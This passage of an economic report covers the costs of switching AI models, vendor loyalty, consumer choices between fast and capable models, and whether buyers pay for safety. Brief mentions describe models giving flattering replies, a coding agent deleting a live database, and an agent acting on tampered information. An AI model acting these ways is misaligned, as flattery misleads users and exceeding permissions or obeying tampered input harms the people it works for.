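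A frontier developer can gain or lose from these arrangements, depending on what its customer used before. In the legal test, a company that switched from Opus alone to GLM with Opus as an adviser would cut its spending on Opus from $954 to less than $250, while a company that had used only GLM would start paying for Opus. In Cursor's test, using Composer workers reduced spending on Opus from $5,153 to $928, though Opus still accounted for more than two thirds of the bill.

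The hardest part of a job doesn't always go to the most capable model. Cursor's run with Composer workers cost 67% more with Fable 5 as the planner than with the weaker Opus 4.8, partly because the workers needed far more tokens to finish when Fable 5 planned. A developer slightly behind the frontier could therefore win some of the difficult work. One that sells only much weaker models would be limited to routine work, which accounts for 29% of spending in the cascade example.

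## What does it cost to switch models, and who switches?

Replacing the AI model in a working product often takes weeks, even when the code change is a single line. Most buyers upgrade to newer models from the same vendor and rarely switch vendors. Those that do switch tend to have very large AI bills for their size, or to buy through marketplaces that make switching easy.

### Three kinds of move

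A company can switch to a newer model from its current vendor, to another vendor's model, or to an open-weight model that it runs itself. Upgrading with the same vendor is usually cheapest, and an in-house model usually takes the most work to set up.

| Cost | What the company has to do | When it usually arises |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite instructions that engineers tuned to the old model | Any switch |
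| Testing | Rerun tests on real tasks and fix the failures | Any switch |
| Tools and permissions | Reconnect databases and other software, and issue new credentials | New vendor or in-house model |
| Stored context | Recreate chat histories and personal settings | New vendor or in-house model |
| Security review | Check who can see the data and who is liable for a leak | New vendor or in-house model |
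| Contracts | Negotiate new terms, perhaps while still paying the old vendor | Mainly a new vendor |
| Staff | Teach employees a new tool, or hire people who can run a model | New vendor or in-house model |

Taboga lists several of these costs among the reasons customers stay with the large US developers. A company that runs an open-weight model itself also needs specialized chips, machine-learning staff and a way to monitor the model. It can avoid most of that by paying another company to host the model, as the startup Lindy did when it moved to DeepSeek.

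Running a model in-house can still be worthwhile for a large company. Pinterest fine-tunes open-weight models on its own data and runs them in its own cloud. Its chief executive said that each transaction costs less than 8% of what it would with a comparable closed model, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. That figure probably leaves out the salaries of the people who train the models.

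### How long a switch takes

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the previous year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

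In 45% of cases, either performance dropped after the switch and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently".

VentureBeat didn't ask whether the new model came from the same vendor. Other evidence suggests that most switches are upgrades with the same vendor, so many of these slow swaps probably were too. Even these upgrades, the easiest kind of switch, can therefore take weeks.

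How much work a switch takes depends heavily on how an application uses its model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied 3,931 changes that programmers made to publicly shared software, all related to models that vendors had withdrawn. The table gives the median change for each type of application.

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines of code added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
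| Agent or other tool use | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a collection of documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the extra training doesn't carry over to a new model. Marshall reports that PayPal decided to fine-tune less partly for this reason. Only 62 of the changes involved fine-tuned models, so the last row is a rough estimate. Line counts also leave out testing time, and fewer than 5% of the programmers' notes mentioned a set of tests. Some of the smallest changes may have been quick because nobody checked the results.

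Careful testing takes longer, but a company can reuse much of the work. At the software company Tursio, the first move to a new model took a couple of months. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that reduced this to a couple of weeks. Engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for any it fails, and repeat until it passes them all. They then check that the application's existing work still runs.

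### Two moves from Claude to DeepSeek

Firetiger sells agents that investigate faults in its customers' software. It had used Anthropic's Claude models for a year when it tried replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the open-weight DeepSeek 4.0 Pro. Firetiger's *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything* reports that Sonnet completed 94% of the company's test tasks and DeepSeek 65%. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering raised its score to 80%, but it still failed more than three times as often as Sonnet.

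Firetiger then used an automated loop to rewrite the prompts and the descriptions of the agents' tools. One problem was that DeepSeek had to be told to consider which other systems a code change might affect, which Claude usually did on its own. After Firetiger moved three types of agent to DeepSeek, their annual cost fell from about $606,000 to $231,000.

Lindy, whose AI assistant manages email and calendars, moved most of its traffic from Claude and Google's Gemini to DeepSeek v4 Flash in May and June 2026. Škvorc says in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that this cut the cost of that traffic by about 90%. Before switching, Lindy replayed real tasks on several models and found that the same model could score differently depending on which host ran it.

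Kimi K2.5 did well on those tests, but when Lindy gave it to a small group of customers, one said the assistant seemed to have had "brain surgery overnight". So with DeepSeek, Lindy started with a small share of users, including its own staff, and increased that share as long as customers kept using the product. Škvorc recommends collecting at least a few weeks of this usage data, because customers who dislike a change may leave without complaining.

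Both accounts come from companies that completed the move and were pleased with the savings. Companies that gave up have less reason to publish their results, so these accounts probably make switching look more successful than it usually is.

### Which costs have fallen

Marketplaces and gateways have made it much easier to connect software to a new model. Vercel says in *The AI Gateway for developers* that customers can move existing software to its gateway by changing one web address, with "Same calls, no rewrites".

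Shared standards also make switching easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools and data, so a company can often keep its connections when it changes models. Taboga still counts MCP as a source of switching costs, because someone has to set up credentials and access rules for each connection.

AI can also do some of the rewriting and testing. In Kim's study, 43% of the changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author, though Kim doesn't estimate how much time this saved. Lindy, like Firetiger, used software to improve its prompts automatically. Anthropic describes a slide-making agent whose developers can measure the quality, cost, speed and errors of a new model in less than six hours.

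A gateway doesn't remove the need for such tests. Kim concludes that already having one makes the change smaller, but the medians don't clearly support this. Projects that already had a gateway or similar layer added a median of 20 lines of code, and those without one added 8. The projects with gateways may have been larger.

### When a switch pays for itself

Switching is worthwhile if the monthly gain, multiplied by the number of months the new model will stay worth using, exceeds the one-time cost. The gain can be a lower bill, better work or both.

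Suppose a migration costs $60,000 and saves $10,000 a month, so the company breaks even after six months. If a better option arrives after four months and the company switches again, it will have saved only $40,000 and lost $20,000 on the first migration.

This rule helps explain why companies with large bills are more likely to switch. Firetiger saves about $31,000 a month, which would repay a $60,000 migration in two months. A 50-employee company with median AI spending would save only about $700 a month by moving to open-weight models, so it would need seven years to recover the same $60,000.

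Rapid progress can also give a company a reason to wait. Suppose the company in the first example expects a model in four months that would save $15,000 a month instead of $10,000, and each migration costs $60,000. The table compares its choices over two years.

| Plan | Total savings | Migration costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now and stay | $240,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Wait four months, then switch | $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
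| Switch now and again in four months | $340,000 | $120,000 | $220,000 |

Waiting is the best plan here, though switching now would also be profitable. But a company that has switched once already has its tests and procedures in place, so its second migration may cost less. If that migration cost only $20,000, switching twice would net $260,000 and beat waiting. Companies that learn to switch cheaply can therefore adopt new models as they come out, while others have reason to skip several generations.

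A better model is nearly always on the way, so a company that keeps waiting for one never saves anything by switching. Waiting makes more sense when the current vendor may cut its prices, as Anthropic did several times in late 2026, because the company then saves money without migrating.

### Buyers who stay with their vendor

The mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures (2025) is the clearest evidence that buyers stay with their vendors. Over the previous year, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, 23% had not switched models, and 11% had changed vendor. Among those who switched models, about one in seven went to another vendor.

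Menlo's respondents were building AI applications at large companies and startups, so they should find switching easier than most buyers do. But the three categories may hide companies that added a second vendor while keeping the first. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if customers seem loyal. The survey is also old for this market. Menlo estimated then that open-weight models trailed closed ones by nine to 12 months. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated the gap at about four months, so switching from a closed model to an open-weight one now means giving up less capability.

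Many of OpenAI's large customers kept older models that still worked well enough instead of upgrading. Wang and colleagues conclude that switching costs are rising and that vendors who won customers early have an advantage. This conclusion favors OpenAI, in which their firm, a16z, has invested.

"Works well enough" could also mean that these companies would gain little from a newer model, even if switching cost them very little. If that is the main reason companies keep older models, making migration cheaper won't lead many of them to switch.

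### Buyers who leave

Lindy had to switch models to survive. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that its payments to Anthropic exceeded its payroll for more than two dozen employees. Press reports said that Lindy had left Claude entirely, but Škvorc explains that Claude Sonnet still runs when a customer selects it or a task needs more intelligence. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*, Lindy's chief executive said he would go back if Anthropic lowered its prices.

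Lindy and Firetiger are small companies whose products consist largely of calls to a model, so the model is one of their biggest costs. Larger companies have more often moved only part of their work. AT&T uses open-weight models for less demanding tasks, such as summarizing code, while its developers still use frontier models for complex programming. Gergely reports that the cost of some advanced tasks fell by as much as 56% after AT&T began using a router, with a 2% drop in quality.

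Some buyers have little attachment to any particular model. Vercel (2026) reported in May that its customers showed "no loyalty to specific labs" in their use of open-weight models. Vercel inferred this from their traffic, and the customers may have had other reasons for switching. The heaviest workloads on its gateway used more than 30 models on average, so those customers had already done the work needed to switch. Marshall quotes an executive at Tetrate, which sells a router, as saying that some customers no longer care which model they get. Even so, Tetrate's customers usually try automatic selection with one team first, and adopt it more widely only if the answers are as good and the costs are lower.

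Even on OpenRouter, where changing models is technically easy, customers have tended to stay with either closed or open-weight models. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) analyzed weekly use from August 2025 to February 2026. A 10% rise in the price of one group of models, such as a developer's flagship models, raised demand for a typical alternative by about 1.3% if both were closed or both were open-weight, and by less than 0.1% otherwise.

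Lisk's estimates depend on an assumption about how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, although the contrast between the two kinds held up when Lisk changed it. The data also end before open-weight models took over most of OpenRouter's tokens in 2026. Small price changes may not have been enough to make customers cross over, while a tenfold price difference and much better open-weight models were.

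### Why the leading models change so quickly

The most popular models change every few months, even though few buyers in Menlo's survey changed vendor. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel have a "half-life" of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old.

Much of this turnover could come from growth. On OpenRouter, traffic doubled about every two months in the year to November 2026. At that rate, if all the new work went to the latest models and no existing work moved, about half the traffic would be on models that customers had adopted in the past two months. Vercel's traffic may have grown more slowly, but its figures alone don't show how many customers replaced a model they were already using.

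Figures from the data software company Databricks are stronger evidence of replacement. They come from Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, so they need some caution. In the six weeks between late September and early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2% to 38% of the closed-model tokens on Databricks' gateway, while Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5% to 0.6%. Fable's traffic could have held steady only if total closed-model traffic had grown ninefold, so customers almost certainly moved work off Fable.

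Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both come from Anthropic, so a customer could switch between them without changing vendor. Fable 5.1 completed 96% of Databricks' coding tasks at an average cost of $7.47, while Opus 5.5 completed 89% at $1.62. If Fable's customers moved to Opus, they accepted a somewhat weaker model for a much lower price. However, OpenAI had also gained ground on Databricks before Opus 5.5 appeared, which suggests that some customers change vendors when a strong new model arrives.

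### When a vendor retires a model

Customers of a closed model sometimes have to switch because the vendor withdraws it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI at least six months for most of its generally available ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a company with more than a dozen AI products that has to switch for this reason about once a year. Each time, it must find a replacement model for every affected product without lowering quality, slowing the service or greatly raising costs.

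Kim estimates that software projects made 82% of replacements after the old model had shut down. Some of those applications may no longer have been in use, and reviewers classified only 40% of the late changes they confirmed as repairs to a live product. But some failures went unnoticed, as when one application identified every dog as a golden retriever after its model disappeared. Kim's data come from public code, which includes many hobby projects, so businesses with paying customers probably react faster.

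Longer notice seems to help customers switch before a shutdown. About 89% of replacements for retired Anthropic models came after the shutdown, compared with 14% for an OpenAI service that customers had a year to leave. Leaving that service also required more rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

Customers rarely move to a competitor when a vendor retires a model. Among the changes that named a new model, 8% switched to a different vendor and another 16% added a second vendor. Most programmers chose the successor their vendor recommended. This agrees with Menlo's finding that buyers usually upgrade with the same vendor, although these programmers could not keep the old model.

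Some organizations manage these changes centrally. Duke University's Office of Information Technology told users to replace nine retiring models by deadlines in July and August 2026. It also offered a setting called "duke-current", which always points to a capable current model. Users who choose it don't have to update the model name when a model retires, but the model can change before they have tested their applications on the new one.

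Buyers can also keep using a weaker closed model only until the vendor retires it. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and several others, so even a company satisfied with GPT-4 would have to switch. Hosts withdraw open-weight models too. Databricks retired Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from one of its services in February 2026 and recommended an open-weight OpenAI model instead. But a customer who wants to keep an open-weight model can look for another host or run it in-house.

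## Do consumers want the most capable model?

Most people use AI assistants for free, with whatever model the service provides, so few choose between a frontier model and a weaker one. Those who can choose often stay with a faster or more familiar model. Consumers do penalize serious errors, but once answers are good enough, many seem to care more about speed and style than about further gains in capability.

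### The model people get by default

OpenAI's ChatGPT had nearly 800 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). It had 35 million consumer subscribers that July, so about one user in 20 paid.

OpenAI restricts its stronger ChatGPT models to more expensive plans. In October 2026, people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, got Luna, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. They could select "Think" for harder questions, but Luna still answered them. The stronger Sol model required at least a Plus subscription. Individuals who wanted to chat with Astra, the strongest model, needed a Pro plan, which started at $100 a month.

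The popularity of free ChatGPT is weak evidence that people prefer a less capable model, because most of its users can't get a more capable one there without paying.

Consumers may also find it hard to see what they are missing, because someone who gets a wrong answer can't easily tell whether a better model would have got it right. Of the people in Epoch AI's US poll who had used AI in the past week, 58% had looked up information and only 18% had used it for technical tasks. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had an AI judge score the accuracy of more than 250,000 answers that 105 models gave to everyday questions. Differences between the models' average scores accounted for only 9% of the variation.

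### How few people chose reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, which makes it slower but better at hard questions. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to choose one from a menu. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had used one on a given day. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted how few people had used the menu to upgrade from the default model, GPT-4o.

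On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that could choose reasoning for users. Three days later, Altman said that 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers were using reasoning models.

The jump among subscribers suggests that many had stayed with the default out of habit, or because they didn't know what the other models were for. But three days is a short period, and many people were trying a new product. Daily figures also make reasoning look less popular than it was, because someone who saves it for one hard problem a week counts as a user on only one day in seven. Free users had less opportunity to choose it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out that services that offer their best models for free usually put tight limits on their use.

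### The protest over GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools required and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which answers people preferred and when they switched models.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models as the default. In OpenAI's tests with web search, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. On requests designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing flattery can make users less satisfied.

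Many users were furious when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that they mourned models they had used as therapists and friends. The day after the launch, Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reports that he later told journalists, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout."

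Some of the anger was about worse answers, and the people who complained about them wanted more capability. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman explained that the router had broken for part of launch day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber".

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work; some did both. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model, which Lai thinks helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts and all used the protesters' own hashtag, so they help explain why some people objected but can't show how common the feeling was.

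In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing a safety system that switched models during sensitive or emotional conversations, from the default model to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in response to what he called "strong reactions" (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The company had brought GPT-4o back for subscribers who liked its warmth or needed time to move their creative work, and believed that its newer models now met those needs. The 0.1% probably understates demand among people who could choose GPT-4o, because only paying customers had access to it. On the 2025 figures, 0.1% of weekly users would be about 800,000 people, or just over 2% of subscribers.

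GPT-4o's retirement set off a second protest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid". Some business customers kept it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

It is unclear what these users had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 scripted emotional conversations, each run five times per model. An AI judge gave the models nearly identical average scores for empathy, from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The researchers used their own company's scoring product, and its scores may not have measured what users meant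 by warmth. GPT-5-mini was also smaller than the model that had replaced GPT-4o for most subscribers.

### The retreat from automatic routing

OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning on 11 December 2025, four months after GPT-5's launch. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* presents this as a way "to maximize choice".

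The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes a Wired report that gives another reason. An unnamed source told Wired that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning could take minutes. OpenAI told Wired that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the rollback as a way to save money.

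These explanations can both be true. Reasoning uses more computing power, so OpenAI saves money when people choose fast answers and has an interest in saying they prefer them. But its later decisions also favored speed for paying customers. In January 2026, it reduced the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". On 14 September, it ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers too, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety.

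Fewer daily users would be good evidence that people dislike waiting, but much weaker evidence that they value the fast answer more. Someone who leaves during a three-minute wait for tax advice might still be worse off with a quick, incorrect answer.

The preference for speed can't explain why people wanted GPT-4o back, because GPT-5 had a fast model of its own. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people also felt bereft at losing o3, a reasoning model that was slow by design.

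OpenAI has since given more attention to how its models converse. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that focused on tone, relevance and conversational flow, areas where problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI made the default model more accurate and more personal in May, with fewer gratuitous emoji, and let paying users keep the previous version for three months.

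### What people value when they can't see the brand

Blind comparisons measure more directly which answers people prefer. On the website Arena, people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they like better. They can also declare a tie or reject both. Fradkin and colleagues analyzed 128,317 of these votes on English-language requests from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025.

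They estimated how much value people place on accuracy, length, formatting and other features. For someone who doesn't reject both answers, the model converts the difference in value into a probability:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

People penalize serious errors much more than small ones. For an average user, an answer that the AI judge scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy is worth 0.29 units less than a perfect one, and an answer that scores 3 is worth 1.3 units less. If the answers are otherwise the same, the user picks a perfect answer over a 7 in 57% of cases, and a 7 over a 3 in about 73%.

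Style matters too, and people disagree about it. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of users prefer one without. About 46% dislike emoji. A model's general capability has a small additional effect. If two models were equal in accuracy and style, the one that scored ten points higher on the 2025 Intelligence Index would win about 53% of the time. This is only part of the advantage of more capable models, which also win votes by being more accurate.

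Fradkin and colleagues then simulated ways of tailoring answers to people's tastes. The table shows how often users would prefer the tailored answers to ordinary ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user.

| What the service does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for an average user | 54% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for this user | 65% |
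| Picks the best of ten Gemini answers for this user | 61% |
| Chooses a model in advance, using the request and 40 of the user's past votes | 54% |
| Tells Gemini what style this user likes | 68% |

Knowing the user's tastes matters more than knowing the request. The router that achieved 65% often chose less capable models, and its choices had an average index score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini. But much of the router's advantage came from having ten answers to choose from, since ten attempts by Gemini alone achieved 61%. Choosing a model in advance is far cheaper but gained little.

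A developer with a weaker model could use these differences in taste to win customers, but a developer with a frontier model can also adapt its style. The last row suggests that adapting style works at least as well as choosing among ten models. That result depends partly on how much people value web links. If links had no value, the win rate would fall from 68% to 61%.

All the win rates are predictions for simulated users, based on models that were old by November 2026. The researchers also had to assume that a person's tastes stay the same from one request to the next.

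### From votes to purchases

Arena users pay nothing, so their votes don't measure how much they would pay for a better answer. They also judge answers without considering the brand, usage limits or the apps that come with a subscription. The estimates also leave out speed.

A blind comparison of single answers can't measure the attachment people can form to a model over months of conversation. GPT-4o was the best of the ten models for only 3.1% of the combinations of simulated user and request, when an even split would have given it 10%, yet some people felt strongly enough about it to organize a protest.

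In Epoch AI's late-2025 poll, about 35% of US registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week, 24% had used Google's Gemini, and about 57% had used at least one AI tool. The share who used both ChatGPT and Gemini could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%, so the poll doesn't show whether using several assistants is common.

Gemini's monthly users rose by about 30% between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's rose by 5%. Better models may have helped, but Epoch AI also emphasizes distribution. Google has put Gemini into its search engine, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta reported a billion monthly users for its assistant, though some may have opened it by accident. New countries also drove growth, with ChatGPT's daily users in India increasing sevenfold in a year.

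In 2026, OpenAI competed on features as well as models. In September and October alone, it added a Microsoft Word assistant, virtual clothes fitting and credit scores. It had begun testing advertisements on the free and Go plans in February. Advertising gives a company a reason to keep people returning while spending little on each answer, which a fast, inexpensive model helps it do.

Some people pay a lot, though not always for a more capable model. OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan in September 2026, but the $100 plan already included Astra. The extra $400 buys more usage and access to a faster version.

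### Where capability matters, and what carries over to work

OpenAI's choice of models for each product suggests where it expects consumers to benefit most from capability. In October 2026, free users got Luna for chat but the stronger Terra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Plus subscribers could use Astra in Codex and in Work, which handles longer tasks, but not in chat. A person can see whether a program runs or a long task is finished, so a stronger model's advantage is easier to notice there than in chat.

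A quick answer from a free, familiar assistant is often enough for looking up a fact or drafting a short message. People who want company or emotional support are more likely to care about the assistant's manner. It is harder to say what people want for medical and financial questions, because accuracy matters a great deal but most people can't check it.

Employees bring some of these habits to work. Of the recent AI users in Epoch AI's poll, 36% had used AI for work, but only 18% said their employer provided a chatbot. Epoch AI concludes that many people use free or personal accounts at work. Another 18% weren't sure whether their employer provided a chatbot, so the gap could be smaller. An employee with a free account may do company work with Luna even if the company has bought access to a frontier model.

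Habit probably matters less when a business chooses the model itself. Administrators can control which models ChatGPT offers to staff, and OpenAI kept a setting for automatic reasoning in its Business plan after removing it for individual subscribers. Companies that build their own products can also test models before choosing one. But users' tastes still matter if the product talks to them, as Lindy's trial of Kimi showed.

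## Will buyers give up capability for safety?

Buyers will pay to protect their own data, and some refuse to deal with suppliers they distrust. There is much less evidence that they would accept a weaker model to protect other people. The AI incidents of 2026 led to no documented shift in business spending. Some consumers moved to Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, but Claude was among the most capable models available, so most of them probably gave up little capability.

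### Four things buyers call safety

An executive who tells a survey that safety or security matters may mean any of four things.

| What the buyer wants | Example of a failure | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of its data and legal position | A supplier leaks a hospital's patient records | The hospital and its patients |
| Reliable, inoffensive output | A support chatbot insults a customer | The buyer |
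| Agents that stay within their permissions | A coding agent deletes a live database | Usually the buyer |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Almost entirely other people |

Buyers benefit directly when their data stays confidential, answers are dependable and agents follow instructions, so suppliers can charge for these features. But failures can also harm outsiders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that acts on tampered information and harms whoever it is dealing with.

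A lower risk of catastrophe mostly benefits people other than the buyer and seller. Economists call a sale's effects on outsiders, good or bad, externalities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a smaller case, in which an AI system makes intimate images of people without their consent and the victims are harmed. It adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread widely, delayed or hard to trace.

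Suppose switching to a weaker model would cost a company $500 a year in lost work and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in ten billion. The expected benefit to the world is $1,000, so the switch is worthwhile overall. But if the company would bear a millionth of the damage, its own expected gain is a tenth of a cent. Its managers might still switch because they care about other people, but they couldn't justify it as a way to save money.

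### Why hidden safety is hard to sell

A customer can test a model's coding in an afternoon but can rarely check how carefully its developer guards data or tests for dangerous abilities. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell. Similarly, a careful AI developer spends money on safety but may be unable to charge more for it.

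*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that audits and certificates can help because they are hard to fake. A careless developer would have to improve its practices to pass a rigorous audit. But a customer can know that a model endangers strangers and still buy it, so the paper concludes that when most of the harm falls on others, disclosure isn't enough and the law must make companies liable.

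*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tested how people use AI systems whose quality they can't see. Participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Even partial disclosure helped them avoid the bad systems. But those systems performed badly on the participants' own tasks, so the experiment can't show whether people would avoid a model that worked well for them but put others at risk.

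### What people would pay

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimated what US consumers would pay for privacy. In June 2026, 1,999 users of AI assistants chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could refuse both each time. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the developer trained models on them, and whether answers included sponsored content.

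Avoiding human review raised the chance that someone chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar in price lowered it by about one point. Dividing the first effect by the second shows that users valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month. By the same method, they valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training on their conversations at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the values rose to $15.24 for avoiding human review and $4.35 for avoiding training.

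Nobody had to pay these amounts, and people's behavior suggests that they would pay less. Over 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. The hypothetical plans also didn't differ in capability, so the experiment shows how people trade privacy against money, but not against better answers.

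In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 online participants could earn more real money in a shopping task by letting an AI assistant use their personal data. The data might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would offer them a worse deal. A comparison group faced the same expected loss from a random surcharge, so any difference between the groups would reflect concern about privacy itself.

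When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used the assistant, whether the threat was a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak deterred significantly more people than the threat of a surcharge, so uncertainty seems to have made privacy matter more.

The participants then bid for a label that would reveal whether a new AI system kept their data safe. They bought it only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, so it made sense to bid what they thought it was worth. On average, they bid more than its theoretical value. The researchers conclude that verified privacy need not put a supplier at a disadvantage. But the stakes were only a few dollars, and the label was perfectly accurate, which real certificates are not.

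People seem less willing to pay for benefits to others. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* also used a choice experiment, on personal AI assistants. Explanations help the user, while lower energy use mostly benefits other people. Participants in a similar experiment in Japan valued transparency more than performance, and performance more than environmental sustainability. These results fit the theory of externalities, though people might care more about preventing a catastrophe than about saving energy.

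Trust may affect whether people pay for AI more than how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for an agent. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant link to the amount. The study measured trust in AI generally, so it can't show how much extra someone would pay a particularly careful developer.

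None of these experiments asked people to choose between a frontier model and a weaker one that posed less risk to the world. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025) describes a plan for a larger experiment with about 5,000 US adults. It would vary performance, price and whether the provider is public or private, so the results could be used to estimate the dollar value people place on performance. But safety isn't among the listed features, and the study was still in development in January 2026.

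### Why polls give a different answer

In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78% preferred mandatory standards for the most advanced AI systems and 8% preferred no regulation. The question was about what rules the country should have, and attached no price or loss of capability to them.

A voter can support strict rules and still buy the most capable model without contradiction. A company that gives up capability on its own may lose business to its rivals, while a rule applies to the rivals too. The poll is therefore good evidence that people want safer AI but weak evidence that they will buy it voluntarily.

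The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the US and Britain for *AI chatbots* (2026). About 84% of active chatbot users had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them weekly or more. That group excludes people who stopped using chatbots because of their concerns, so the figure can't show how often concern changes behavior.

### Excluding distrusted suppliers

Some buyers reject a model however low its price. Taboga explains that banks, hospitals, law firms and public agencies often need documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold liable. A file of model weights can't provide these. Chinese suppliers have a further disadvantage because China's laws can require them to cooperate with state intelligence, wherever their servers are. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek.

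Buyers that exclude Chinese models usually pay more rather than give up capability. In early 2025, DeepSeek R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 but cost far less, so an agency that excluded R1 could get similar performance by paying more for o1. In late 2026, the most capable models on sale were American, so a bank that rejected Kimi to protect its data could buy Claude without settling for a weaker model.

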